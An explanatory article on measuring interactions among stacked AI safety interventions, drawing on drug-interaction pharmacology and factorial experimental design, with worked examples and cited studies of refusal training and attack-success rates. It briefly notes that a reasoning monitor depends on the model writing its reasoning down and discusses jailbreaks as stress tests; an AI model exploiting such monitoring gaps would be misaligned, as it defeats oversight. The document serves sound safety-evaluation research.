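# Interaction effects among stacked safety interventions in AI training pipelines

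## What it means for safety interventions to interact

Developers of large language models usually combine several safety measures. They filter the training data, train the model to decline harmful requests, train it further on written principles, and then add software that monitors the model and blocks some of its outputs. Each of these is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to data, training, weights or deployment meant to make a model safer. The *pipeline* is the ordered sequence of training stages and deployment components that produce and surround the model. Although developers deploy many interventions together, researchers usually test each one by itself, comparing a model that has it with one that lacks it.

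Two interventions *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Separate tests predict the behaviour of a whole pipeline only if the interventions don't interact, or interact in known ways. The definition also needs a stated scale of measurement, because the same four test results (with neither intervention, each one alone, and both together) can show an interaction on one scale and none on another. Pharmacologists and epidemiologists encountered this problem earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

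### From training data to output filters

A pipeline begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. The earliest intervention, data filtering, removes documents from that corpus, such as those on producing pathogens, so that the model is less likely to learn their contents. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers then use *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains it to imitate example responses. *Refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, often starts during SFT, with examples of refusals to such requests.

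The next methods use judgements about which responses are better. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Constitutional training* uses written principles to guide the model's critiques, revisions or preference labels. It provides training data for both SFT and reinforcement learning, so it overlaps with those stages.

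Weight edits change a trained network for a narrow purpose. Unlearning, for example, is meant to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject that the data filter missed. Compression stores the weights with less precision to save memory. It has no safety purpose, but it changes the same weights that unlearning edits.

The last two components operate outside the model's weights. A *monitor* reads the model's reasoning, outputs or actions and flags suspected misconduct. A *filter* blocks inputs, outputs or actions that it classifies as harmful.

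### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

Terfenadine was a hay-fever drug that appealed because it did not make people drowsy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1985. Reports of serious heart problems came only after approval, and concerned patients who were also taking certain antimicrobial drugs or who had significant liver disease. The FDA described these reports in *Hoechst Marion Roussel, Inc., and Baker Norton Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Terfenadine* (1997), its notice proposing to withdraw the drug.

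The enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts almost all of a swallowed dose of terfenadine into fexofenadine before it reaches the general circulation. Fexofenadine relieves the allergy without affecting the heart. Ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, inhibits the enzyme, so unconverted terfenadine builds up in the blood and blocks potassium channels in heart muscle. The muscle then takes longer to recover electrically after each beat, which shows on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval. This delay can trigger torsades de pointes, an abnormal heart rhythm that may be fatal. This can happen at the recommended dose of terfenadine.

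FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* summarises a 1990 case report of a 39-year-old woman who was taking an ordinary dose of terfenadine and treated her own yeast infection with ketoconazole. She had fainting spells, torsades de pointes and a heart-rate-corrected QT interval of 655 milliseconds; doctors regard values much above 450 as prolonged. Investigators later gave six healthy volunteers terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole (NEJM Clinician, 1993). All six then had measurable unconverted terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval, and the investigators stopped the ketoconazole within a week for four of them. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* (Wiśniowska, Tylutki and colleagues, 2016) compared several such studies and found that terfenadine alone lengthened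 the corrected interval by 1 to 18 milliseconds on average, while the mean increase reached 82 milliseconds with ketoconazole.

Trials of terfenadine alone were unlikely to find this, since the dangerous compound hardly circulates in people whose enzyme works. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, adds that drug developers at the time had no routine preclinical test for QT prolongation. Such a test might have revealed the harm.

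Part of this carries over to model training. A component can depend on a condition that its own test takes for granted, as terfenadine depended on a working enzyme, and the danger appears when something else removes that condition. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning similarly depends on the model writing its reasoning down. The cause need not be a component of the same type, since liver disease had the same effect on terfenadine as ketoconazole did. It is also a mistake to generalise from one bad pairing to all pairings. In the studies that Wiśniowska and colleagues reviewed, the antibiotic azithromycin, a weak inhibitor of the enzyme, left terfenadine levels essentially unchanged, while sparfloxacin, an antibiotic that itself prolongs the QT interval, had an effect that added to terfenadine's.

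The drug comparison fails on order and permanence. Ketoconazole does not alter the terfenadine molecule, and a patient who stops taking ketoconazole recovers the enzyme's function. Training stages, however, change the same weights in sequence. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced and may undo its effects, and waiting does not restore the earlier weights. Training on refusals and then on principles can therefore produce a different model from training in the reverse order. Monitors and filters are closer to the drug case, because a developer can switch one off and leave the underlying model unchanged, provided that nobody has used its verdicts in training.

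Pharmacologists also had the advantage of knowing which enzyme was involved, CYP3A4. Drug companies now routinely screen for metabolic interactions, but Wiśniowska and colleagues describe interactions in the drugs' effects on the body as much harder to assess. People who train language models seldom have anything as specific as an enzyme to screen for, so they have to measure outcomes instead.

### One table, several predictions

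Two interventions, A and B, give four possible versions of a model: one with neither, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. All four receive the same harmful requests, and we measure each version's *harmful compliance*, the share of those requests it carries out. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 40% | 20% |
| With A | 20% | 10% |

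VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write p₀₀ for the rate with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the rates with one of them, and p₁₁ for the rate with both. On the *additive scale* an effect is a difference between rates, and the interaction is

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀.

Here A and B each reduce harmful compliance by 20 percentage points when used alone. If their effects were additive, using both would reduce it by 40 points, to 0%. The observed rate is 10%, so the interaction is 10 − 20 − 20 + 40 = 10 points. Because the outcome is a harm, the positive sign means that the pair reduces it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

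On the *multiplicative scale* an effect is a risk ratio, the rate with an intervention divided by the rate without it, and the measure of interaction is

(p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁),

which equals 1 when there is none. Each intervention alone halves harmful compliance. Two halvings predict a quarter of 40%, which is 10%, exactly the observed rate. The measure is (0.10 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.20) = 1, and there is no interaction.

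Some analyses use a third scale, based on odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* sets out the same comparison for odds ratios. On this scale, the predicted combined rate in the example is about 8.6%, so the observed 10% amounts to a slight interaction. Logistic regression, a common way to analyse yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, so a researcher who tests the interaction term in such a model has chosen this scale, perhaps without noticing.

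The disagreement between adding and multiplying is no accident of the chosen numbers. A little algebra shows that the multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by

(p₁₀ − p₀₀) × (p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀,

the product of the two separate effects divided by the starting rate. In the example this is (−0.20 × −0.20) / 0.40, or 10 points. The gap vanishes only if one of the interventions has no effect by itself. VanderWeele and Knol draw the consequence: when both factors affect the outcome, an interaction must exist on at least one of these two scales. To report merely that "an interaction exists" is then to report little more than that both factors do something.

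Even the direction of an interaction can depend on whether it is measured on an additive or a multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol cite lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.50% with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, at 2.99 percentage points, but negative on the multiplicative scale, where the measure is 0.78 and anything below 1 counts as negative.

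The choice of outcome can also create an interaction on the multiplicative scale, even when the models stay the same. In the worked example, harmful compliance rates of 40%, 20%, 20% and 10% are equivalent to refusal rates of 60%, 80%, 80% and 90%. Multiplying the ratios for refusal predicts a combined refusal rate of about 107%, which is impossible, and the measure of interaction falls to 0.84. The additive measure changes sign but not size.

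The right scale depends on the decision. VanderWeele and Knol favour reporting both, but argue that public health needs the additive scale because it counts cases. In one of their examples, a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 9% in another. The ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but a hundred doses cure three extra people in the first group and five in the second, so a doctor with limited supplies should treat the second group. A developer who wants to know how many harmful responses adding B will prevent should also use the additive scale. For every 1,000 harmful requests, B prevents 200 harmful responses when it works alone and 100 when A is already in place. A researcher who wants to know whether B stops the same fraction of the harmful responses A lets through as it does when working alone should use the multiplicative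 scale, which shows that the fraction is unchanged.

A researcher can therefore often find or avoid an interaction by choosing the scale after seeing the results. The remedy is to state the scale and outcome beforehand.

### What counts as "no interaction" for drugs

Pharmacologists have debated the same choice in different terms. *What is synergy?* (Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio, 2015) reviews the two standard reference models, Bliss independence and Loewe additivity. Each predicts the combined effect of two drugs if they do not interact, and researchers then compare that prediction with the observed effect.

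Bliss independence assumes that the drugs act independently. If drug 1 alone affects a fraction y₁ of cases and drug 2 alone a fraction y₂, the expected combined effect is y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* gives an equivalent form, in which the fraction of cases unaffected by both drugs is the product of the fractions unaffected by each. In the worked example, half of the original harmful compliance remains after A alone and half after B alone, so a quarter should remain after both. For safety interventions that reduce failures, Bliss independence is the multiplicative scale applied to failure rates.

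Loewe additivity starts from dose. Its central case is a sham experiment in which a drug is its own partner. Two half-tablets of the same medicine should count as one tablet, with neither synergy nor antagonism, however oddly the effect changes with dose. For doses x₁ and x₂ the condition is

x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ = 1,

where X₁ and X₂ are the doses at which each drug alone would produce the combined effect. Unlike Bliss independence, the formula requires the whole dose-response curve for each drug.

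The sham experiment also applies to training. Let the dose be the number of refusal examples, and let A and B be two batches of 1,000 examples of the same kind. Using both is the same as using one intervention with 2,000 examples. If the benefit levels off early, 1,000 examples might cut harmful compliance from 40% to 20%, and 2,000 only to 18%. Bliss independence predicts 10%, so the pair is classified as antagonistic. If the benefit comes mostly at higher doses, 1,000 examples might cut compliance to 35%, and 2,000 to 10%. Bliss independence then predicts about 31%, so the pair looks strongly synergistic. By Loewe's standard, there is no interaction in either case, because A and B are the same intervention. *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* reports the same pattern in simulated drug pairs that were additive by Loewe's definition. They looked antagonistic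 by the Bliss method when their dose-response curves were shallow, and synergistic when the curves were steep.

According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a study of antibiotic combinations, the rivalry between Bliss independence and Loewe additivity rests partly on a misreading, since the original literature defined Bliss for drugs with different targets and Loewe for drugs with the same target. By that rule, a data filter and an output filter would call for Bliss, and two sets of refusal examples for Loewe. Tang and colleagues are more cautious, noting that little is known about whether the mechanistic justifications match reality, and they would use both models to select combinations for closer study. Their caution seems right for language models, where two training sets that look different may change the network in much the same way.

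At a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, pharmacologists agreed only that anyone who claims synergy should name the reference model, as in "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". Tang and colleagues found this insufficient, because researchers still tended to favour whichever model predicted the weaker combined effect, which made synergy easier to claim. They propose reserving "strong synergy" for combinations that beat both predictions, and "antagonism" for combinations that do worse than the better single drug. Under this definition, a pair of safety interventions could fall well short of both predictions and still not count as antagonistic, as long as it beat the better of the two alone.

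### Rates near zero

Models often comply with almost none of the requests in a safety test, so measured compliance rates cluster near zero. The resulting *floor effects* distort interactions measured on the additive scale and leave little data for estimating them on the multiplicative scale.

A failure rate cannot fall below 0%. If the interventions' separate reductions sum to more than the starting rate, the additive prediction is negative, so an interaction will always appear, regardless of how the interventions affect each other. For example, two interventions that each remove 80% of failures always interact on the additive scale.

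Small samples cause the other problem. Suppose the true rates of harmful compliance are 1% with neither intervention, 0.2% with either alone and 0.4% with both. If their effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 0.04%. The real rate is ten times that and twice the rate with either intervention alone, so it would be better to use only one. But a test of 500 requests would produce, on average, one failure for each single intervention and two for the pair. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, and about 13% of such tests would find no failures in the combined model. Zero failures in all three versions with interventions could therefore occur whether the interaction was absent, useful or harmful.

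Testers can get above the floor by sending many more requests, though the pair in this example needs 10,000 to yield about 40 failures. They can also make the requests harder, for example by wrapping them in jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat safety training. If jailbreaks raised every rate sixtyfold, to 60%, 12%, 12% and 24%, the same 500 requests would produce 300, 60, 60 and 120 failures, and the harm from combining would be clear. Harder requests give the test more statistical power, but the result would strictly apply only to jailbreaks, because interventions may interact under attack and not in ordinary use, or the other way round.

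### Synergy, redundancy, interference and reversal

The following invented cases all start from 40% harmful compliance.

| | A only | B only | Both | Adding predicts | Multiplying predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 30% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Redundancy | 20% | 20% | 19% | 0% | 10% |
| Interference | 10% | 40% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Reversal | 20% | 30% | 35% | 10% | 15% |

In *synergy*, the pair achieves more than expected on either scale. A common reason is that a behaviour can arise by two routes, so blocking one leaves the other open, and testing either intervention alone would undervalue it. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler, 2025) gives the biological example of two related genes that can stand in for each other. Disabling one may do little, and the pathway breaks only when both are disabled.

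*Redundancy* means that two interventions stop mostly the same failures, so the second adds little. In the table, B gives a 20-point improvement alone but only a one-point improvement once A is in place. Nothing has gone wrong inside the model, but it would be a mistake to count A and B as two separate layers of protection.

*Interference* is an interaction in which one intervention weakens another. For example, B might be training that protects private data and has no effect of its own on harmful compliance. Adding it to A raises harmful compliance from 10% to 25%, which cuts A's benefit from 30 points to 15. Both scales predict 10% here, because they differ only when both interventions have separate effects. A test of B would miss the interference if it measured only privacy, or if it measured harmful compliance on a model without A.

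The four rates are not always enough to distinguish redundancy from interference, because the pair does worse than predicted in both cases. It helps to check which requests get through the pair. If the interventions are redundant, these are largely the requests that got through A alone, whereas interference lets through requests that A alone had stopped.

*Reversal* occurs when an intervention that helps in one setting does harm in another. For example, B alone lowers harmful compliance from 40% to 30%, but adding B to A raises the rate from 20% to 35%. Epidemiologists call this a qualitative or crossover interaction. It is the only type that a change of scale cannot remove, because a rate that rises does so whether the change is measured as a difference or a ratio. A developer who had tested A and B only separately would have good evidence for each, but would get better results by shipping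 A alone than by shipping both.

Controlled measurements show that effects in language models can combine in ways that separate tests don't predict, though a clear example comes from coding prompts rather than safety training. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) varied the output format, persona and urgency of coding requests, with three settings for each. It tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models, and defined interaction on the additive scale, as the observed pass rate minus the sum of the baseline and the three separate effects. In the GPT-4o family, the combinations lowered the pass rate by 3 to 12 percentage points more than that sum predicted. The largest gap was 12.2 points, or about 20 problems, when requests to GPT-4o-mini combined JSON output, an expert persona and moderate urgency. Some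 combinations with large losses included constraints that were neutral or helpful alone.

Both the smaller and larger GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect, and a structured format improved results in the reasoning model o3-mini. Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that longer prompts may account for some of the loss, since every added constraint also adds text. Their measure also doesn't separate pairwise interactions from any effect specific to combining all three constraints. Still, the same combinations had different effects in different model families, so an interaction found in one model is a reason to test the next model rather than assume it behaves the same way. The number of versions to test grows quickly, because p interventions that are each either on or off have 2ᵖ combinations. Seven interventions already require 128 versions of a model, before anyone varies the order of training.

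## Factorial and ablation designs for training pipelines

Testing every combination of interventions takes many training runs, so papers on safety training usually test only some of them. Some researchers add one component to a baseline model. Others perform an *ablation*, which removes one component from the full system and measures the change. Each method compares two versions of a model, and if the interventions interact, the two methods can give very different estimates of the same component's effect. A *factorial design* varies several interventions together to test their combinations.

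### Adding a component and removing it

Suppose harmful compliance is 40% with neither of two interventions, 10% with either alone, and 9% with both. The measured effect of each intervention depends on the comparison. Adding it when the other is absent lowers harmful compliance by 30 percentage points, while adding it when the other is already present lowers it by 1 point.

| Comparison | Credit to A | Credit to B |
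|---|---|---|
| Add each to the baseline | 30 | 30 |
| Remove each from the full system | 1 | 1 |
| Add A, then B | 30 | 1 |
| Add B, then A | 1 | 30 |

Every row is correct for some purpose. A developer who drops A from the full system loses 1 point, and a developer with no protection who adopts A gains 30. Mistakes come from using a figure for the wrong purpose. A team that removes each component in turn, finds each worth 1 point and drops both will be back at 40%. A team that tests each component alone and adds the results will expect a 60-point reduction from a rate of only 40%. With synergy, summing the effects of adding each component alone understates the joint effect, and summing the effects of removing each one overstates it. In the previous section's invented example, each intervention is worth 10 points when added alone and 25 when removed from the pair, while the pair together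 achieves 35.

*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trains tool-using agents on repaired versions of their own failures. It reports that removing the step in which a verifier re-scores the repairs raised the success rate of attacks on a standard agent benchmark from 54.0% to 62.1%. That difference measures the effect of re-scoring with everything else in place, and re-scoring alone might have a much larger or smaller effect.

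*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) instead adds four components one after another to the model Qwen3-8B. Adding supervision from safe reference answers raised the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.34% to 49.74%, and the last two components cut *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests, from 14.40% to 1.20%. The last two components were tested only with the earlier ones in place, so adding the components in a different order could change how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

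### Main effects and interactions in a 2×2 design

Two interventions that are each on or off give a 2×2 factorial design, whose four versions have the rates p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ from the previous section. The *main effect* of an intervention is the average change it makes over the settings of the other:

main effect of A = ½[(p₁₀ − p₀₀) + (p₁₁ − p₀₁)]

main effect of B = ½[(p₀₁ − p₀₀) + (p₁₁ − p₁₀)].

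The interaction is A's effect with B present minus A's effect with B absent:

interaction = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀).

Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences. It is the additive measure from the previous section with its terms reordered, so the same points about the choice of scale apply.

For the redundant pair, each main effect is ½(−30 − 1), or −15.5 points, and the interaction is −1 − (−30), or +29 points. No developer would see a change of 15.5 points, because it averages the 30-point drop from adding A without B and the 1-point drop from adding A when B is already present. When an interaction is this large, the main effects mean little without the four individual rates.

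Regression coefficients are also easy to misread, because they depend on how the analyst codes "off" and "on". *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, compares the two usual codings. If off is 0 and on is 1, the coefficient for A is its separate effect when B is absent, here −30. If off is −1 and on is +1, the coefficient is half the main effect, here −7.75. The interaction coefficient is 29 under the first coding and 7.25 under the second, although both describe the same four models. Some researchers also halve the difference-in-differences so that it has the same form as a main effect, and their figures need doubling before they are compared with results from the formula above.

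A factorial design also needs fewer training runs than an equally precise design that adds one component at a time. Four interventions have 2⁴, or 16, combinations. If a developer trains one model for each combination, eight models have A and eight lack it, and the same is true of B, C and D, so each main effect compares the average of eight models with the average of the other eight. To match that precision by adding one component at a time, the developer would need eight baseline models and eight models for each intervention, 40 in all, and would learn nothing about how the interventions combine.

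### Half the combinations: a worked fractional design

A fifth intervention would raise the number of combinations from 16 to 32, and repeating each combination multiplies the number of training runs further. A *fractional factorial design* tests only a chosen subset of the combinations. This causes *aliasing*, which means the experiment cannot separate two effects because they vary together across the chosen combinations.

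The standard half-size design for four interventions tests eight of the 16 possible combinations. Here A is data filtering, B is refusal training, C is constitutional training and D is an output filter, with + for on and − for off. The design includes all eight combinations of A, B and C. In each one, the sign of D is the product of the other three signs (D = ABC), treating + as +1 and − as −1.

| Version | A | B | C | D = ABC |
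|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | − | − | + |
| 3 | − | + | − | + |
| 4 | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + |

Each intervention is on in four models and off in four, and every pair of interventions appears in all four on/off combinations equally often. Because D always equals ABC, the product ABCD is +1 in every row. Statisticians write this as I = ABCD and call it the defining relation, from which the aliases follow. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BCD, since A times itself is always +1, so the contrast for data filtering also contains the three-way interaction of the other interventions. Multiplying by AB gives AB = CD, so these two interactions have identical columns. If the estimated AB interaction is 10 points, data filtering might be duplicating refusal training, or constitutional training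 might be duplicating the output filter, and no analysis of these eight models can distinguish the two explanations. A contrast of zero could also mean that two large interactions of opposite sign cancel out.

The *resolution* of a design describes how severe its aliasing is. In a resolution III design, main effects are aliased with two-way interactions. In a resolution IV design, like the one here, main effects are not aliased with two-way interactions, but some two-way interactions are aliased with each other. A resolution V design allows all main effects and two-way interactions to be estimated separately, provided that interactions among three or more components are negligible.

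Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used this eight-version design to test four aids for a coding agent: document retrieval, a validator, a check before the agent may stop, and a sheet of reminders. They rejected one-at-a-time ablation because it would miss two components that help only in combination. Retrieval lowered quality on their validation tasks by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other main effects were within 0.011 of zero. Their eight published averages also give a contrast of about −0.010 for retrieval combined with the stopping check, which is necessarily the same as the contrast for the validator combined with the reminders. This ambiguity does not matter here because the value is about as large as its standard error.

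A resolution IV design is therefore good for finding which interventions matter on average, but poor for finding which pairs conflict. A developer who finds a large two-way contrast has to train more versions, most simply the other eight. No half-size design for four interventions does better. With five interventions, a half-size design of 16 models reaches resolution V, so a developer who can train every combination of four interventions could study five with the same number of models, as long as three-way and higher interactions are small. That assumption is harder to accept for training stages that all change the same weights than for, say, separate filters.

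Researchers can also choose the combinations at random. Shyamal and colleagues studied designs in which every experimental unit receives each treatment with some probability, and proved that a probability of one half is close to optimal for learning interactions of any order. The method suits experiments on cells, where one dish holds thousands of units. It would also suit filters and monitors, which a developer can switch on or off for each request. It saves less work for training stages, because each combination still needs its own training run.

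### Training runs as the unit of replication

A claim that an intervention works is a claim about a training procedure, which is partly random. Training again with a different *seed*, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, gives a somewhat different model. Depending on the set-up, the seed fixes the starting values of new weights, the order of the training examples and other random choices. A single comparison on a safety test with thousands of prompts can therefore look more precise than it is.

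The measured rate for one model therefore has two sources of error. If true rates vary between runs with standard deviation σ, and the test uses n independent prompts, the variance of the measured rate is

σ² + p(1 − p)/n.

Adding prompts reduces only the prompt-sampling error, not the variation between training runs. With a rate of 10%, 1,000 prompts and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the prompts contribute a standard error of about 0.95 points, and the total is about 3.1. With 100,000 prompts the total is still 3.0, so another training run would help far more.

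With one training run per version, a 2×2 design cannot distinguish an interaction from random variation between runs. If the one model trained with both interventions happens to turn out 5 points worse than that recipe usually does, the measured interaction shifts by 5 points. Adding more test prompts does not fix this, because they only measure that particular model more precisely.

Single runs are nevertheless common. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of when agents decide to use tools, used "one recipe and one seed for every model" in its refusal fine-tuning, according to its appendix. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) ran their main comparisons with one seed and repeated selected versions with two more. Refusal of harmful prompts varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 1.10 percentage points, depending on the model.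 This variation is small, but it mattered for the model Fanar, which met the researchers' target of 90% refusal in only two of three runs.

Task order is worth varying as well as the seed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3-8B on three ordinary tasks in succession with no safety measure. Attack success after training had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across three seeds but ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across the six possible task orders. Running three seeds at a single task order would have estimated attack success precisely for that order but would have been misleading about the others.

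Prompts can depend on one another too. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when parts of them are translated. Each harmful behaviour contributes three matched pairs to a main effect. The analysis resamples whole behaviours because treating the pairs as separate observations would overstate the evidence.

Deployment components such as filters take fewer resources to replicate, because a tester can run the same trained model with and without them. Any peculiarity of the model that affects both measurements equally cancels out in the comparison. The tester still needs several trained models to learn whether a filter works equally well across models.

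### Why an interaction needs more runs

Suppose a 2×2 experiment trains n models in each of its four conditions, and results vary independently between runs with the same variance σ². The average for each condition then has variance σ²/n. When independent quantities are added or subtracted, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of that quantity's weight.

The main effect weights each of the four averages by +½ or −½, so its variance is 4 × (½)² × σ²/n = σ²/n. The interaction, measured as the difference-in-differences, weights each average by +1 or −1, so its variance is 4 × 1² × σ²/n = 4σ²/n. This is four times the variance of the main effect, so the standard error is twice as large.

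In a two-by-two design, the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so if the interaction is also half as large, its ratio of effect to standard error is only a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so restoring the ratio takes 16 times as many runs. For example, suppose the main effect is 10 points, the interaction is 5 points and the run-to-run standard deviation is 5 points. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting the main effect therefore takes about two models for each of the four versions, or eight in total (slightly more after a correction for small samples). Detecting the interaction takes about 32 per version, or 128 in total. An experiment sized to detect main effects will usually be far too small to rule out interactions.

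Halving the difference-in-differences, as some researchers do, reduces its standard error and its size together and leaves the required number of runs unchanged.

The rule of sixteen applies to modest interactions. In the redundant pair, the interaction is 29 points and each main effect is 15.5, so detecting the interaction takes only about 1.1 times as many runs as detecting a main effect. Near-complete redundancy is therefore easy to detect when all four versions are trained. Partial redundancy is hard to detect, for example when an intervention loses a third of its benefit when combined with another.

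The equal-variance assumption is also doubtful for safety tests. Compliance rates can vary only slightly among models that almost never comply with harmful requests, but they can vary a lot among unprotected models. In such cases, extra runs are most useful for the versions with high and unstable rates.

### Testing many interactions at once

Four interventions have six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. If none of these eleven interactions exists and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. Measuring harmful compliance, over-refusal and several kinds of jailbreak multiplies the number of tests, and so does trying more than one scale.

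Correcting for multiple tests makes the threshold for significance stricter. The Holm method limits the chance of making even one false claim in a family of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false claims among those that pass. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, one of eight interactions in refusal remained significant under Holm's method. In that interaction, translating a second part of the request into Spanish lowered refusal by DeepSeek less than translating the first part had. The corresponding test for unsafe compliance was not significant.

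Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real interactions harder to detect, and the experiment probably had too few runs to begin with. An interaction that fails a corrected test in a small experiment has therefore not been ruled out. It is better to choose in advance the two or three pairs of interventions that a known mechanism suggests might interact, test those with adequate replication, and treat results for the other pairs as suggestions for further work.

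### Five ingredients of a small language model

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) reports a replicated factorial experiment on language model training, though it does not test safety training. Sengupta trained small models, with about 51.5 million active parameters, on different combinations of five ingredients and measured their loss, a measure of next-word prediction error. The ingredients were mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token to a few of many subnetworks), the Muon optimiser, a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a recurrent memory, extra normalisation, and a gate on the output of attention.

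Testing every combination of the five ingredients would have required 32 versions. Sengupta trained 16 of them with two seeds each, for 32 main runs. The 16 form the resolution V half-fraction in which the product of the five signs is always +1, where an ingredient's sign is +1 if present and −1 if absent. They include each ingredient alone, every set of three, and all five together, but not the version with none.

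| Ingredient | Average change in loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | −0.0983 |
| Muon optimiser | −0.0506 |
| Recurrent hybrid | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0194 |
| Attention gate | +0.0018 |

The standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.0036. After adjusting for fifteen comparisons, Sengupta judged effects against a margin of about ±0.0043. Four main effects and six of the ten two-way interactions exceeded it. The largest interaction, between Muon and the hybrid, was +0.0122. Sengupta defines an interaction as half the difference between one ingredient's effect with and without the other, so each ingredient changes the other's benefit by about 0.024. Muon lowered loss by roughly 0.063 without the hybrid and 0.038 with it, if the three-way interaction aliased with this pair is negligible. The gains mostly combined because the interactions were small relative to the largest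 main effects, though not relative to the gain from extra normalisation.

An add-one test would have made the attention gate look useful. In the seed for which Sengupta also trained the plain baseline, the gate alone lowered loss by 0.019, but averaged over the tested combinations it had no useful effect. The design does not identify which other ingredient took over the gate's benefit. It also does not show whether the best version, which had all five ingredients, would be better without the gate, because Sengupta did not train the other four without it.

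Adding a second seed changed the conclusions. With only one run per version, Sengupta had to estimate noise by Lenth's method, which assumes that most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. Because many of the smaller effects were real, this gave a run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.020, nearly six times the value from repeated runs. Only the three largest main effects stood out. Two seeds still give little information about any single version, and Sengupta notes that versions with the same seed saw the same data, so their errors may be correlated.

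### A retrieval pipeline with one apparent interaction

Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that finds passages in long documents and gives them to a language model to answer questions. The study involved no training, for safety or otherwise. Each combination answered 24 questions with each of two models, and 759 of the 768 planned runs produced a score. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers.

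A completeness check, which looks for parts of the question that the answer has missed and searches again, raised the average score by 0.39. Searching by table of contents raised it by 0.18. Splitting the question into sub-questions raised it by 0.12, but this gain was not significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Adding neighbouring passages had no effect.

Of the eleven interactions, only the one between the completeness check and the table of contents had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. The estimate, again halved, was −0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to −0.01. Table-of-contents search added 0.30 points without the completeness check and only about 0.06 with it. Both features fill gaps in the retrieved evidence, which could explain the overlap. Chong calls the overlap only suggestive, because one such result in eleven uncorrected tests is "about what chance alone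 would produce". The estimate also shrank to −0.07, with intervals that included zero, when two other models graded the same answers.

Chong's caution is right, and it applies equally to the ten interactions that appeared negligible. The experiment tested each combination once per question on each model, and it would have missed an interaction half the size of the reported one. Its results are consistent with mostly additive features, but they don't rule out small departures from additivity.

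### Crossing one safety measure with another

Few published experiments fully cross two safety-training interventions. A non-exhaustive literature search found one complete 2×2 design, by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. They asked how to keep a model safe while a developer fine-tunes it on ordinary tasks (writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions).

*Supervised replay* and *distillation* used the same 500 examples, mixed into the training data for each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Supervised replay trains the model to produce the supplied answers. Distillation trains it to match the original model's scores for each possible next token, so that it stays close to its earlier behaviour. The researchers trained versions with neither intervention, each alone, and both, on two models and in three task orders. They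 measured attack success on 240 harmful requests and over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| | Neither | Replay only | Distillation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, attack success | 38.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | 3.5% | 24.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% |
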